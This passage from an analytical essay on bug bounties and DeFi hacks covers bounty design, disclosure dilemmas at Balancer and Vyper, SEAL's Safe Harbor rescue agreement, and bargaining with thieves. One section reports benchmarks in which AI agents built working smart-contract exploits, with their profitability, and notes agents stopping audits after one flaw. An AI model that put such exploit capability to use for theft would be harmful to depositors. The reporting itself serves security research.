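Before the change, anyone could earn from $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The VIP scale mostly keeps that rate for critical flaws, but for a smaller group. A researcher qualifies for the VIP tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Those without a sufficient record on HackerOne can send up to four reports while they build that record.

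If Wang and colleagues are right about the two kinds of researcher, GitHub's plan is a reasonable way to get more people searching for flaws, because it pays more to the professionals who respond to money and less to the people who would report anyway. Its weakness is that it offers skilled newcomers a third of the VIP rate for a first critical flaw, whereas Google's higher rewards were open to everyone and attracted several such newcomers.

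The plan looks worse as a way of diverting attackers. Zhou and Hui objected that public bounties offer everyone the same price. GitHub now has two prices, but it offers the higher one to people who have repeatedly reported what they found, so a stranger with one critical flaw and a buyer waiting gets the lower offer.

### When a barrier helps the attacker

Oyama and colleagues extend the race model to ask whether such rules benefit the company that receives the reports. They add a cost of taking part, which could be the time needed to build a demonstration or a deposit at risk. Expert white hats join only if they expect to earn at least that much. Attackers never send reports, so they pay nothing. The company, for its part, now has to pay for reading reports, and its total cost is

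damage from attacks + bounties paid + β × total search effort by white hats

where β is the burden of handling the reports that each unit of searching generates.

In the main example, which has ten attackers, raising the cost of taking part by about a third cuts the number of experts from 26 to 9. The volume of reports falls by about 60 per cent, and successful attacks rise by 41 per cent. If reading reports is free, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3, even though it pays fewer bounties. As β rises, the company saves more by receiving fewer reports, while the extra damage stays the same. Once β passes about 0.21, the barrier lowers the company's total cost.

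That threshold is in the model's own units, so a company can't look up whether it is above or below it. But the threshold rises with the damage a successful attack would do to the company, from 0.12 when the damage is 10 to 0.85 when it is 100. In the second case, the bounty no longer covers the cost of taking part, and every expert leaves. The companies with the most to lose therefore need the strongest reason to put up a barrier.

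Raising the bounty only partly repairs the damage. In one version of the example, the company raises it from 17.3 to 19.7 and keeps 42 per cent of its experts, but its total cost still rises. A company that can adjust its bounty freely never gains from the barrier at these values, because it could get fewer reports more cheaply by paying less. The platform may not notice the problem, because each remaining expert has fewer rivals and wins more often, so average earnings rise even though attackers also do better.

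All the reports in the model come from experts searching for severe flaws, so it contains no spam. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of an anti-spam rule, a serious gap that Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. The model cannot show that GitHub or Immunefi made a mistake. It does show that a rule that requires time or money from experts will drive some of them away, so some severe reports will be lost. A filter that rejected only worthless reports would save the same reading time without that loss. Such filters are hard to build, and every good report they reject by mistake discourages experts in much the same way as a fee.

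Oyama and colleagues also derive a check that a company can run on its own records. A rule has certainly helped if

savings on reading and bounties > cost of a successful attack × fall in valid severe reports

The check assumes that attackers find every flaw the lost reports would have covered, so a rule can fail it and still be worthwhile. For a protocol with $10 million at risk, though, losing a single severe report outweighs any likely saving on reviewers. A company whose worst flaw would cost it $50,000 can be much stricter.

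### AI agents in the race

The technology that produces false reports can also find real flaws. Smart contracts give the clearest measurements of this ability because a simulated theft has a dollar value. In a study Anthropic published in late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues gave ten AI models 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Between them, the models produced working exploits for 207. To exclude attacks the models might have read about in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. The three best models exploited 19 of them, for $4.6 million in simulated takings, though two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that.

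They then ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, with exploits worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, so a thief using it would have made a profit of about $109 per exploit. A white hat paid 10 per cent of the funds at risk would have earned $369, for a net loss of more than $3,100. A proportional bounty can therefore leave many small contracts that only thieves find worth searching. A contract's developers could have scanned their own code for about $1.22, without having to search thousands of other contracts.

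Other people soon acted on both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue for the first contract with SEAL, a blockchain security group, an anonymous white hat recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers had no way to contact the developer of the second contract, and four days after their agent found the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. Two flaws are far too few to show how often different people find the same flaw, but they are consistent with more overlap than Atefi and colleagues found in browsers.

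Later tests show AI agents improving rapidly, especially at attacking contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 71 per cent of exploit tasks in a test built with the investment firm Paradigm, against 33.3 per cent for GPT-5 about six months earlier. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the test's data and found at least four flaws labelled high-severity that nobody could exploit in practice, so the exact scores may be somewhat unreliable. In *CyberChainBench*, from June 2026, the best scores were 43.7 per cent for exploiting flaws, 37.5 per cent for detecting them and 23.4 per cent for repairing them. The top agent took $57.4 million in simulation from 200 contracts, at a cost of $2.39 per contract. Those contracts were all known to be vulnerable, so that figure excludes the cost of searching contracts that have no flaws.

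Cheaper searching can help attackers more than defenders. In the earlier invented race between five attackers and five white hats, attackers won 54 per cent of the time when the bounty was 10. If AI halves the cost of searching for everyone, they win 58 per cent of the time, because the side with the larger prize increases its search by more. If AI halves the cost only for white hats, attackers win 44 per cent of the time. In the version of the model that Oyama and colleagues use, only relative effort matters, so an equal fall in costs does not change the odds. In both versions, the defender gains only if white hats get more out of the tools than attackers do.

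The gap between attacking and repairing matters more for developers than for bounty hunters. A bounty hunter, like a thief, needs only one flaw and a working demonstration, so the agents help both about equally. A developer has to find every flaw and fix it without breaking anything else. OpenAI observed that agents asked to audit code sometimes stop after finding one problem.

The race model also counts a white hat who finds a flaw first as the winner, which ignores the time a report waits to be read. Google warns researchers that a report may wait a couple of weeks for assessment when the load is heavy. If a white hat had reported the second contract's flaw on the day the AI agent found it, and then waited two weeks for a reviewer, the attacker would have exploited the flaw ten days before the review.

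## Warning users and rescuing funds before a fix: Balancer, Vyper and the Safe Harbor agreement

A defender may read and believe a report at once but still be unable to fix the flaw. Wormhole only had to run a single function to fix the flaw satya0x reported, and did so within a day. But other DeFi teams have given up the power to change some of their contracts, so that users don't have to trust them with that power. If one of these contracts turns out to be unsafe, the money in it has to be moved out, and most of it belongs to depositors who won't move it until someone warns them.

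Thieves can read any public warning meant for users. Coordinated disclosure normally avoids this problem by waiting for a fix, but a contract that can't be changed will never have one. DeFi teams also copy each other's code, so a team that has secured its own protocol can endanger the copies by explaining the flaw. Even an unannounced fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone can compare the new code with the old.

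Balancer, an exchange where users deposit tokens in shared pools for others to trade against, has tried both keeping flaws secret and warning users about them. In March 2023, a finder called Kankodu reported a flaw in the Vault, the unchangeable contract at the centre of Balancer's second version. Balancer later explained on its forum that it had postponed disclosure until it found a better solution, because the flaw did not affect existing deposits and the team could watch for attempts to use it. The solution was a new Vault, and Balancer published the disclosure only once the third version of the exchange was running.

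### Balancer's warning of August 2023

The next serious report did concern existing deposits. According to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*, GothicShanon89238 submitted it through Immunefi on 11 August 2023. Some of Balancer's pools rounded tiny trades slightly in the trader's favour. The gain would normally be less than the cost of the transaction, but in these pools a trader could borrow the tokens, pay no trading fee and repeat the trade until the pool's prices were badly wrong. The flaw exposed $242 million of the roughly $1 billion on Balancer.

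Balancer paused the pools it could, which stopped trading but still let users withdraw. Most of the other pools relied on tokens whose code could be replaced to block the attack. These measures cut the amount at risk to about $40 million.

On 22 August, eleven days after the report, Balancer published a list of the vulnerable pools, put a notice on its website and urged depositors to leave, but did not explain the flaw. Fernau reported in *Balancer Discloses Critical Vulnerability With $33M At Risk* that the exposed pools then held 4 per cent of all deposits. Most of the money at risk left within 48 hours, and Immunefi says that 95 per cent of depositors withdrew safely. The crypto news site Unchained reported that users had withdrawn more than $200 million by the time Balancer's estimate of the remaining risk had fallen to $10 million. Some of these withdrawals were probably an overreaction,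 but Balancer had also advised people to leave pools it had already protected.

The thefts began on 27 August. A proposal to Balancer's token holders, veballer.eth's *Decide on direction of restitution for affected LPs in Boosted Pool*, put the losses at about $980,000 on Ethereum and $215,000 on Optimism, another blockchain. Together, these losses were half a per cent of the funds the flaw had originally exposed. Less than twelve hours after the first attack, thieves hit Beethoven X, a protocol built from a copy of Balancer's code. BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023) estimated Beethoven X's loss at $1.1 million, slightly more than its estimate for Balancer.

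Unchained quoted a critic who compared warning the public on Twitter to asking hackers to attack. The timing gives the critic some support, because anyone who already knew how to exploit the flaw on 22 August had every reason to strike that day, before users withdrew their money. The thieves attacked five days later and took what remained, which suggests that they worked out the flaw after reading the warning. BlockSec found that one of them had prepared the funds for the attack 163 days ahead. That thief may have known about the flaw earlier, but BlockSec interpreted the preparation as a sign of an experienced repeat offender.

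Balancer's warning could have been the right decision even if it caused the thefts. Suppose a warning leads users to withdraw 95 per cent of $40 million but makes the theft of the remaining $2 million certain. Without a warning, the expected loss is $40 million multiplied by the chance that somebody else finds the flaw, so warning users is better whenever that chance is above 5 per cent. Balancer had no fix coming for those pools, so it would have had to stay silent for as long as people kept money in them, and over that time the chance could easily have exceeded 5 per cent.

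That sum leaves out losses at Beethoven X. Balancer had timed its warning for its own users, and Beethoven X's depositors bore about half of the total loss that resulted. BlockSec said that promptly notifying projects that have copied the code is an unsolved problem. Privately messaging every such team would help, but anyone can copy public code without telling the original developers, and each additional recipient could leak the vulnerability.

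Balancer's restitution proposal described the stolen deposits as largely unattended and suggested giving owners 60 days to report their losses, as a first step towards deciding on repayment. Token holders approved it with no votes against. Balancer paid GothicShanon89238 $1 million, its largest bounty to date, for the vulnerability report. Without that report, the thieves might have been able to target the whole $242 million.

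### Vyper and Curve, July 2023

A month earlier, another group of defenders had only hours to act, because the first sign of trouble was a theft. Vyper is a programming language for smart contracts, and its compiler turns developers' code into the code that runs on the blockchain. In three releases from 2021, the compiler mishandled a lock meant to stop anyone from calling a contract again while an earlier call is still under way. As a result, the lock did not work even when developers had used it correctly.

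The Vyper team fixed the fault in its next release, late that year. It admitted in a post-mortem that it had not realised what the fault meant for contracts already in use, and had not notified the protocols that ran them. The description of one of the two changes called the fault an optimisation problem. The old contracts kept their broken locks, and for about 20 months anyone who compared the releases could see evidence of the fault. This had the drawbacks of both silence and publication, because attackers could learn of the fault but depositors had not been warned. A member of the project later said that the attackers had searched deep in its release history.

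On 30 July 2023, someone took $11 million from a pool belonging to the lending service JPEG'd. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* describes what followed from the perspective of the rescuers, a loose group of auditors and researchers. Times are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Hour | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The first theft, from the JPEG'd pool |
| 14:00 | Researchers trace the flaw to the compiler and delete their public messages about it; attackers drain a second pool |
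| 15:00 | Attackers drain a third pool; researchers realise that a large pool on the exchange Curve is also vulnerable |
| 16:00 | Researchers start writing their own exploit to rescue Curve's funds, and publish the affected compiler versions |
| 19:00 | A working exploit is ready; five minutes later, someone else takes the funds |
| 21:00 | A second exploit is ready, for the 3,100 ether that the group could still recover |
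| 22:00 | Someone else takes that too, and later returns it |

The group had tried to keep the list of affected versions quiet, because it would have made Curve's pool easy to identify as a target. It gave up at 16:00, when several teams were investigating separately and rumours had spread. Chen finds it plausible that disclosing the versions early harmed the rescue, and estimates that another half hour could have saved $18 million. But attackers had already used the flaw on three pools before the disclosure and may not have needed the list. The theft at 19:00 used a different method from the group's exploits, so Chen doubts that anyone in the group leaked them.

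Chen partly blames the way security firms earn their reputations. An auditor who is first to explain an attack gets attention and new clients, while any harm from explaining it too early falls on someone else's depositors. A bounty programme can make silence a condition of payment, but that gives firms that aren't seeking a bounty no reason to stay quiet.

One of the day's more successful rescues was partly accidental. Trading bots watch pending transactions, copy any that look profitable and pay to go first. A bot can therefore take the funds an attacker is trying to steal before the bot's owner knows about the attack. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *Benevolent hacker pulls back $5.4 million targeted in $52 million Curve Finance*, reports that a bot belonging to a trader called c0ffeebabe.eth got ahead of an attack on Curve in this way. The trader returned the $5.4 million the bot had taken,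 which may be the same money that Chen's group had just missed. Total losses came to $52 million.

### Taking money in order to save it

If Chen's group had been half an hour faster, its members would have held millions of dollars of other people's money, taken the same way a thief would take it, with only their word to show what they intended to do with it. Bug bounties do not help here, because their safe harbours normally cover research rather than rescues, and Immunefi's rules forbid finders to try an attack on the live blockchain. Research is also what AI researchers have asked model developers to protect.

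A rescuer who plans to return everything still faces the expected penalty, dF in the reporting inequality, while someone who stands by faces none. In a hypothetical example, a rescuer sees a 2 per cent chance of a prosecution that they would pay $10 million to avoid, so their expected penalty is $200,000. If their only motive is a reward of 10 per cent of the funds they save, they would step in only to save more than $2 million.

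The theft from Nomad, a bridge like Wormhole, showed that this hesitation could lead to larger losses. On 1 August 2022, more than 300 addresses took about $190 million from the bridge over a few hours. Some belonged to people trying to keep the funds from the thieves. The Security Alliance (SEAL), whose early members helped with the response, writes in *Safe Harbor* that other white hats "stood by, willing to help" but felt unable to act.

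Nomad settled the legal question three days after the theft, when it announced that it would treat anyone who returned at least 90 per cent of what they had taken as a white hat, let them keep the rest and not prosecute them, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Bridge Nomad Offers 10% Bounty After $190 Million Hack* (2022). People had already returned $9 million by then. Soon after the offer, The Block's *Nomad has recovered $22.4 million after hackers drained $190 million* reported that the total had reached $22.4 million. Nomad eventually recovered $38.8 million from white hats, about a fifth of the loss, according to the Security Alliance's *Crypto ❤️ Security Researchers* (2024).

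The first $9 million came back with no promise of money or immunity, so some of these people would have returned the funds anyway. The rest may have come from rescuers who had been waiting for legal cover, or from thieves who thought 10 per cent and no prosecution was a good deal. Nomad could not distinguish between them because its test depended only on how much they returned. This makes its offer similar to the deals that other protocols have struck with outright thieves. The offer also came too late to encourage bystanders to rescue funds.

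### The terms of the Safe Harbor agreement

The Security Alliance (SEAL) responded by having protocols make the promise before an attack. Its *Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement & Related Materials* (2023) is a standard contract that a protocol adopts in public. It permits strangers to take the protocol's funds during an attack, provided that they hand them over. The protocol's token holders approve the contract by vote, its security team signs it, and its users accept it through the website's terms of service. Users thereby agree that a rescuer may take their deposits, that the reward may come out of those deposits, and that a failed rescue may lose them.

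The permission applies only to an attack that someone else has started or is very likely to start at any moment, and only if the rescuer is confident that an ordinary bounty report would not protect the money. GothicShanon89238 could not have relied on it, because there was time to report. It is less clear whether Chen's group could have. An attack on Curve's pool was plainly imminent, which seems to satisfy the contract, but SEAL's guidance for rescuers, *Safe Harbor for Whitehats*, is stricter and tells anyone with enough time to build their own attack to call SEAL's emergency line instead. Under that guidance, the agreement mostly protects bots and people who have an exploit ready when the attack begins.

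Rescuers must send everything they take, less reasonable transaction costs, to a recovery address that the protocol has published in advance. A protocol may let them deduct the reward first. They must transfer the funds as soon as practicable, and if they still hold them after six hours, they must tell the protocol why. A bot's owner may not know that it has rescued funds, so the agreement gives owners until they discover the rescue, up to 72 hours after it. Some protocols have simplified these deadlines. *SEAL Safe Harbor*, the terms of the lending protocol Euler, gives 72 hours whether a bot or a person made the rescue.

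The default reward is 10 per cent of the value rescued. Protocols can change the percentage and cap the reward, for each rescuer or for the whole attack, but they can't withdraw from the agreement once a rescue is under way. On default terms with no cap, c0ffeebabe.eth would have been entitled to $540,000. If the two sides disagree only about what the reward is worth, each appoints a valuer and the reward is the average of the two valuations. If the valuations are more than 30 per cent apart, a third valuer decides. Disputes over whether the rescuer deserves a reward go to three arbitrators in Singapore.

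Protocols also choose whether rescuers may stay anonymous, may use a pseudonym or must prove their legal name. In every case, rescuers must declare that they are not under sanctions, are not involved in litigation over other exploits and did not start the attack themselves.

In return, the protocol and its users give up their right to sue and promise not to complain to the authorities. The contract cannot bind prosecutors or regulators, as stated in its risk disclosures to rescuers. It also can't stop claims by third parties, such as another protocol that loses money because of the rescue. Even the users' promise is uncertain, since a court might not accept that a vote of token holders binds every depositor. The owners' advance consent should still make a rescue harder to prosecute as theft, and Pettigrove and Bacina, in a commentary on the agreement, expected it to reduce the risk of prosecution.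 In the inequality, the agreement lowers d, but not to zero. If a protocol sues despite having adopted the agreement, a legal defence fund that works with SEAL can help the rescuer.

### Rewards for rescue and the risk of staged attacks

A reward for rescuing funds from an attack could tempt someone to launch one. A finder might exploit a flaw from one address, "rescue" the money with another and collect the reward. The agreement forbids this, but the protocol may not be able to prove who controls an anonymous address. SEAL's guidance on *Safe Harbor* therefore recommends that protocols cap the rescue reward at or below their top bug bounty, so that an honest report always pays at least as well. SEAL's *Safe Harbor for Lawyers* suggests a reward of 10 per cent of the rescued funds, capped at $1 million.

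Adopters have chosen different caps on rescuers' rewards. ENS's *Adopt The SEAL Safe Harbor Agreement* sets the terms for a service that gives Ethereum accounts readable names, and Lido's *Safe Harbor* sets them for a protocol that earns rewards on users' ether. Balancer adopted the agreement too. Immunefi has its own version, in which rescuers send funds to the protocol's vault on the platform and earn up to 60 per cent of the programme's maximum reward for a critical bug. That maximum is $50,000 in Immunefi's programme for its own contracts, so a rescuer could earn at most $30,000.

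| Terms | Reward | Cap | Payment for rescuing $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL's recommendation | 10% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Balancer | 10% | $1 million per rescue | $1 million |
| ENS | 10% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Lido | 10% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Immunefi's own programme | Up to 60% of top bounty | $30,000 | Up to $30,000 |

Immunefi's formula keeps the largest rescue reward below the largest bounty, whatever a protocol decides to pay. If Immunefi used SEAL's suggested terms for its own contracts, someone with a serious flaw could earn twenty times as much from a staged rescue as from a report. But a $30,000 reward may not be enough for a genuine rescuer who has to act within minutes and might be questioned by the police. A protocol that wants to offer a generous rescue reward without encouraging staged rescues has to raise its bug bounty as well.

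### Balancer's rescuers in November 2025

Balancer used the agreement on 3 November 2025, when attackers exploited another rounding flaw in its second version. Trail of Bits writes in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) that it had reported the risk of rounding problems to Balancer in an earlier audit, before such attacks were widespread. The security firm Cyvers put the losses at about $128 million, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025).

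Outside rescuers returned $3.86 million, equal to 3 per cent of that figure. *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, by Xeonus and 0xDanko, lists six of them. One anonymous rescuer saved $2.68 million on the Polygon blockchain, and BitFinding saved $964,000 on Ethereum. Balancer required legal names and checks against sanctions lists, but did not make the anonymous rescuers' identities public. The three who identified themselves qualified for 10 per cent, about $380,000 between them, in the same tokens they had returned.

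Other efforts secured larger sums. Certora, a security firm already working for Balancer, helped it move $4.1 million out of pools that attackers had not yet reached. The agreement did not apply to that operation, and Certora received no reward under it. StakeWise, which issues some of the affected tokens, recovered about $19.7 million on its own.

It is hard to tell how much of the $3.86 million Balancer would have recovered without the agreement. People returned $5.4 million after the attack on Curve and $38.8 million after the one on Nomad, both without such an agreement. The attacks also differed too much for a fair comparison, since hundreds of people had hours to copy the Nomad theft. The agreement clearly did settle the reward and the procedure beforehand, so Balancer did not have to improvise an offer as Nomad did.

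The other three rescuers, all on the Arbitrum blockchain, returned about $49,000 but never identified themselves, so they forfeited roughly $4,900 in rewards. On Balancer's forum, some users objected to the identity checks. One argued that people who take money back from criminals are in particular danger if their names leak, and that the rule would discourage future rescuers. The Arbitrum rescuers returned the money anyway, but their rewards would have been so small that they probably didn't matter much to them. Someone who had rescued several million dollars would have to weigh a much larger reward against the same danger.

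## Bargaining after the theft: Poly Network, Euler, Mango Markets and Uber

Most protocols have no rescuer or prior agreement when their funds are stolen, but they can still write to the thief. The stolen funds sit at a public blockchain address, and anyone can send that address a tiny transaction with a note attached. According to CertiK's *A Grey Area* (2023), this is often the only way to reach an anonymous attacker. The notes are also public, so depositors, other thieves and the police can follow the bargaining.

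The theft from Sentiment, a small DeFi protocol, followed the usual sequence. An attacker took almost $1 million on 4 April 2023. The next day, Sentiment offered to let the attacker keep $95,000 and promised not to take legal action if the rest was returned by 8 a.m. the following morning. Otherwise, it would pay the $95,000 to anyone who helped identify the attacker. The attacker returned most of the money on 6 April. Blockworks' *Bribing Hackers Seems to Work* reports that Sentiment recovered about $900,000, let the attacker keep $66,000 and agreed to stop investigating the attacker's identity.

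Protocols usually offer about 10 per cent, the share Immunefi recommends for an honest report. Once a thief has the money, though, the reporting inequality changes. Write b for the share the protocol lets the thief keep, and d′ for the chance of punishment that remains after a deal. Leaving conscience aside, the thief does better by accepting when

(d − d′)F ≥ (s − b)V

The left side is the expected punishment that the thief avoids by settling, and the right side is the money the thief gives up. In the earlier $10 million example, the thief expected to keep 30 per cent. Accepting 10 per cent would mean giving up $2 million to avoid an expected penalty of at most $1 million, so the thief refuses.

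The protocol could change that by offering 20 per cent, which would cost its users another $1 million. It could achieve the same result by doubling the chance of punishment to one in five, or by getting exchanges to freeze enough coins that the thief expects to keep only 20 per cent. Tracing and threats can therefore be as effective as a more generous offer, and the two largest recoveries suggest they are often more effective.

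### Poly Network, August 2021

Poly Network lets users swap tokens across blockchains. On 10 August 2021, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took more than $610 million in over a dozen cryptocurrencies. Poly Network wrote to the attacker the same day. It also published an open letter warning that police in any country would treat the theft as a major economic crime. Later it offered a bounty and flattered the attacker by saying it hoped people would remember "the biggest white hat hack" in history.

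The attacker complained that Poly Network had turned people against them before they could reply, and denied planning to launder the money. By then, Tether, which issues the dollar-linked token USDT, had frozen $33 million of the stolen coins. The attacker asked whether Poly Network could get these unfrozen in return for another dollar-linked token. Poly Network did not answer, but the attacker began returning funds the next day.

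The Poly Network attacker had returned about $260 million when Kharif and Mehrotra (2021) described the case in *Hackers in one of the largest crypto thefts ever returned half*. The attacker moved the rest into a wallet that needed several keys to open, and eventually gave Poly Network the last key. Nearly everything except the frozen USDT was recovered. Poly Network paid a bounty of 160 ether, then worth about $486,000, which was less than 0.1% of the amount stolen. The attacker returned the bounty too and asked Poly Network to share it among the affected investors.

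The Poly Network attacker gave back the bounty, so it probably wasn't what persuaded them to return the funds. They claimed to have taken the money "to keep it safe" after spotting the bug, and also to have done it for fun. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, saw the attacker try to launder some of the coins by converting them back and forth, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another tracing company, thought the attacker had realised how hard it would be to cash out and had chosen the safest option. SlowMist, a security firm, also announced that it had found the attacker's email address, IP address and device fingerprint.

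Robinson's explanation is that s, the share the thief can keep, was low, while SlowMist's announcement would have raised d, the chance of getting caught. Both factors arose within about two days, so it is impossible to say which mattered more. Refusing the bounty doesn't establish the attacker's motive either, because an attacker who feared prosecution would also have wanted to look like a white hat.

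### Euler, March 2023

On 13 March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from the lending protocol Euler using flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The attacker exploited a flaw in a function that let users donate small balances to Euler's reserves. Euler had added the function in an overhaul the year before, according to The Defiant's *Euler Hacker Was ‘Just a Regular Guy’*.

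Euler offered to let the attacker keep 10 per cent of the stolen funds, or almost $20 million. Unless the attacker returned the rest, Euler would pay $1 million for information about them. The attacker responded by moving about $1.78 million into Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. They then asked Euler for a secure way to talk, but later stopped replying. On 21 March, Euler announced the $1 million reward.

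The attacker began returning the money four days later. In messages signed "Jacob", they apologised for having "messed with others' money, others' jobs, others' lives", as quoted in DL News' *Euler Finance hacker returns stolen funds amid ongoing negotiations, reveals identity*. A final transfer of 10,580 ether, worth about $19 million, arrived on 3 April, according to CoinDesk's *Euler Says All 'Recoverable Funds' Stolen in $200M Hack Have Been Returned* (2023). Euler then withdrew the reward. Euler Labs' *War & Peace* (2024) values the returned assets at about $240 million, which is more than the attacker took, presumably because much of the money was in tokens tied to ether, and ether had risen in price.

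The last transfer alone was worth about as much as the 10 per cent share Euler had offered. The attacker returned that too, so the offer can hardly have been decisive. The $1 million reward for information was a twentieth of the size of the offer, yet the order of events suggests it had more effect. Rachel Lin, head of the trading protocol SynFutures, told Blockworks that tracing had been central to identifying Jacob and forcing the return. But several things happened in those two weeks, including private negotiations, so the reward may not have been the only reason the attacker returned the money.

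The attacker also seems to have had no clear plan for the money. They told DL News that they had wanted to prove to themselves that they could exploit something in DeFi. Laundering started early, according to Morrison Foerster, the law firm that helped negotiate for Euler, but it did not get far. The attacker, an amateur holding $197 million at a public address, may have feared other thieves as well as the police. Blockworks' *Euler Exploiter Says ‘Sorry,’ Returns Stolen $177M* notes that the theft had attracted the attention of North Korean hackers, and Euler Labs says that the Lazarus Group, the best known of them, intervened during the recovery.

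Hugh Brooks, then CertiK's director of security operations, told Blockworks that laundering so much money would be daunting for an amateur, while professional groups rarely return anything. Calling the offer a bounty may also matter more than its size. David Schwed of the security firm Halborn suggested that a thief may find it easier to give back most of the money if they can think of the small part they keep as a bounty they earned.

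### How often the money comes back

CertiK's study found 25 protocols that were attacked between October 2020 and March 2023 and recovered money after negotiating, though only four recovered all of it. Together they lost about $1.35 billion and got back $992 million, or 73 per cent. The attackers kept 23 per cent, and the rest was lost or frozen.

The 73 per cent covers only protocols whose attackers returned something, so it does not measure how often offers succeed. The study left out every thief who ignored an offer, including Wormhole's. Poly Network also accounts for almost half of the money. The other 24 protocols recovered about 56 per cent, if Poly Network's frozen USDT is counted as unreturned.

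CertiK's *Shifty Negotiations* (2023) repeated the exercise six months later. The number of returns had gone up, but the share of money returned had fallen to 65 per cent. The additional cases involved about $180 million in losses, of which less than $6 million, or about 3 per cent, was returned. In a separate comparison of major exploits, CertiK found a recovery rate of 6 per cent from April 2023 onwards, against 84.8 per cent in the first quarter, when Euler made up most of the total. CertiK attributed the drop to falling crypto prices, but a simpler possibility is that Euler was unusual.

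CertiK's counts of all thefts give a very different picture from its sample of successful negotiations.

| Period | Thefts included | Lost | Returned or frozen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 to March 2023 | Only those with some return | $1.35 billion | $992 million | 73% |
| February 2020 to September 2023 | All | $10.75 billion | $997 million | 9% |
| January to June 2025 | All | $2.47 billion | $187 million | 8% |
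| January to June 2026 | All | $1.32 billion | $115 million | 9% |

The low figures don't measure how often bargaining succeeds either. The losses include phishing and other scams, where the victim is often an individual who never gets to negotiate, and the recoveries include money that nobody bargained for. CryptoPotato's *$181M Recovered From Hackers, But Crypto Still Lost $620M in Q2* (2025) shows that almost all of the 2025 recoveries came in the second quarter. In that quarter, the operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million stolen from Cetus, an exchange, and arranged its return without the thief's cooperation. CertiK probably counted that money as recovered, in which case all other recoveries came to about $25 million, or 1 per cent of losses.

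Measuring how well bargaining works would require a record of every offer, including those that got no answer. CertiK did not compile one, though it describes some failures. The lending protocol Exactly lost $7.6 million in 2023, offered $700,000 and got no reply. Filda lost $2 million and recovered about $250,000, but the attacker kept the rest despite being offered a bounty.

Protocols have continued to make deals, mostly over fairly small thefts. Digital Money Box's *CrediX Hacker Returns $4.5M After 6-Day Heist* (2025) describes several from 2025. FullyCrypto (2025) covers the deal made by the lending protocol Loopscale, and MEXC's *Crypto Hacker Returns Majority of $209K Exploit in Rare Whitehat Resolution* (2026) covers a later one by the trading protocol Renegade.

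| Protocol | Amount taken | Offer to the attacker | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKsync, April 2025 | About $5 million | 10% | 90% returned within 72 hours |
| Loopscale, April 2025 | $5.8 million | 10% and a release from liability | All returned |
| GMX, July 2025 | About $42 million | $5 million | $40.5 million returned |
| CrediX, August 2025 | $4.5 million | A payment from the protocol's treasury | A promise to return the funds within 48 hours |
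| Renegade, May 2026 | $209,000 | 10% | About $190,000 returned |

The CrediX case shows how easily a deal gets counted as a recovery. On 4 August CrediX announced an agreement for the attacker to return the money, but the headline presented this as the attacker returning it. Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* attributes the result at GMX, an exchange, partly to the ease of tracing funds on a blockchain, which also fits the Poly Network and Euler cases.

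By contrast, most of the money taken in the largest thefts of 2026 was still missing at mid-year. According to CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026), attackers took $291 million from Kelp DAO and $285 million from Drift in April. Even if all of the money frozen or returned in the first half of the year had come from those two thefts, 80 per cent of their losses would still be missing. CertiK attributes only $152 million, across 204 incidents, to flaws in code, so neither theft can be in that category. Hacken attributes about 52 per cent of the damage in 2025 to North Korean groups. These groups have ways to launder money and little fear of arrest, so a 10 per cent offer gives them almost nothing they need.

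### Mango Markets and what a protocol can promise

A thief who accepts an offer has to trust the people behind the protocol to keep their promise, which, like SEAL's agreement, does not bind prosecutors. Avraham Eisenberg's dealings with Mango Markets, a trading and lending protocol, tested how much protection such a promise gives.

In October 2022, Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's token. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow about $110 million of other users' deposits (CertiK puts the figure at $117 million). Prosecutors say he did not intend to repay it. He openly called this a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said it was legal. Mango's token holders voted on a settlement under which he returned $67 million and kept the rest. He therefore kept between $43 million and $50 million, or about 40 per cent, which was four times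 the usual share.

The authorities arrested Eisenberg anyway. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and market manipulation. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) called it the first criminal case about manipulating crypto through open-market trades. The article also quoted a lawyer, Jonathan Schmalfeld, who doubted that the fraud law applied because Eisenberg had not lied to anybody, or even "to the machine."

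The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions in 2025. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, he found that prosecutors had brought the commodities charges in the wrong district and had not proved the false statement that wire fraud requires. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing told users that pressing the "borrow" button meant promising to repay. The platform itself had also calculated the collateral's value, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

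Prosecutors appealed and filed their arguments on 22 December, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also compare the protocol to the software banks use to approve loans, and point out that people could pause the protocol, as they did after the exploit. If they succeed, they will undo one of the few court victories for "code is law", the idea that anything a smart contract allows is permitted.

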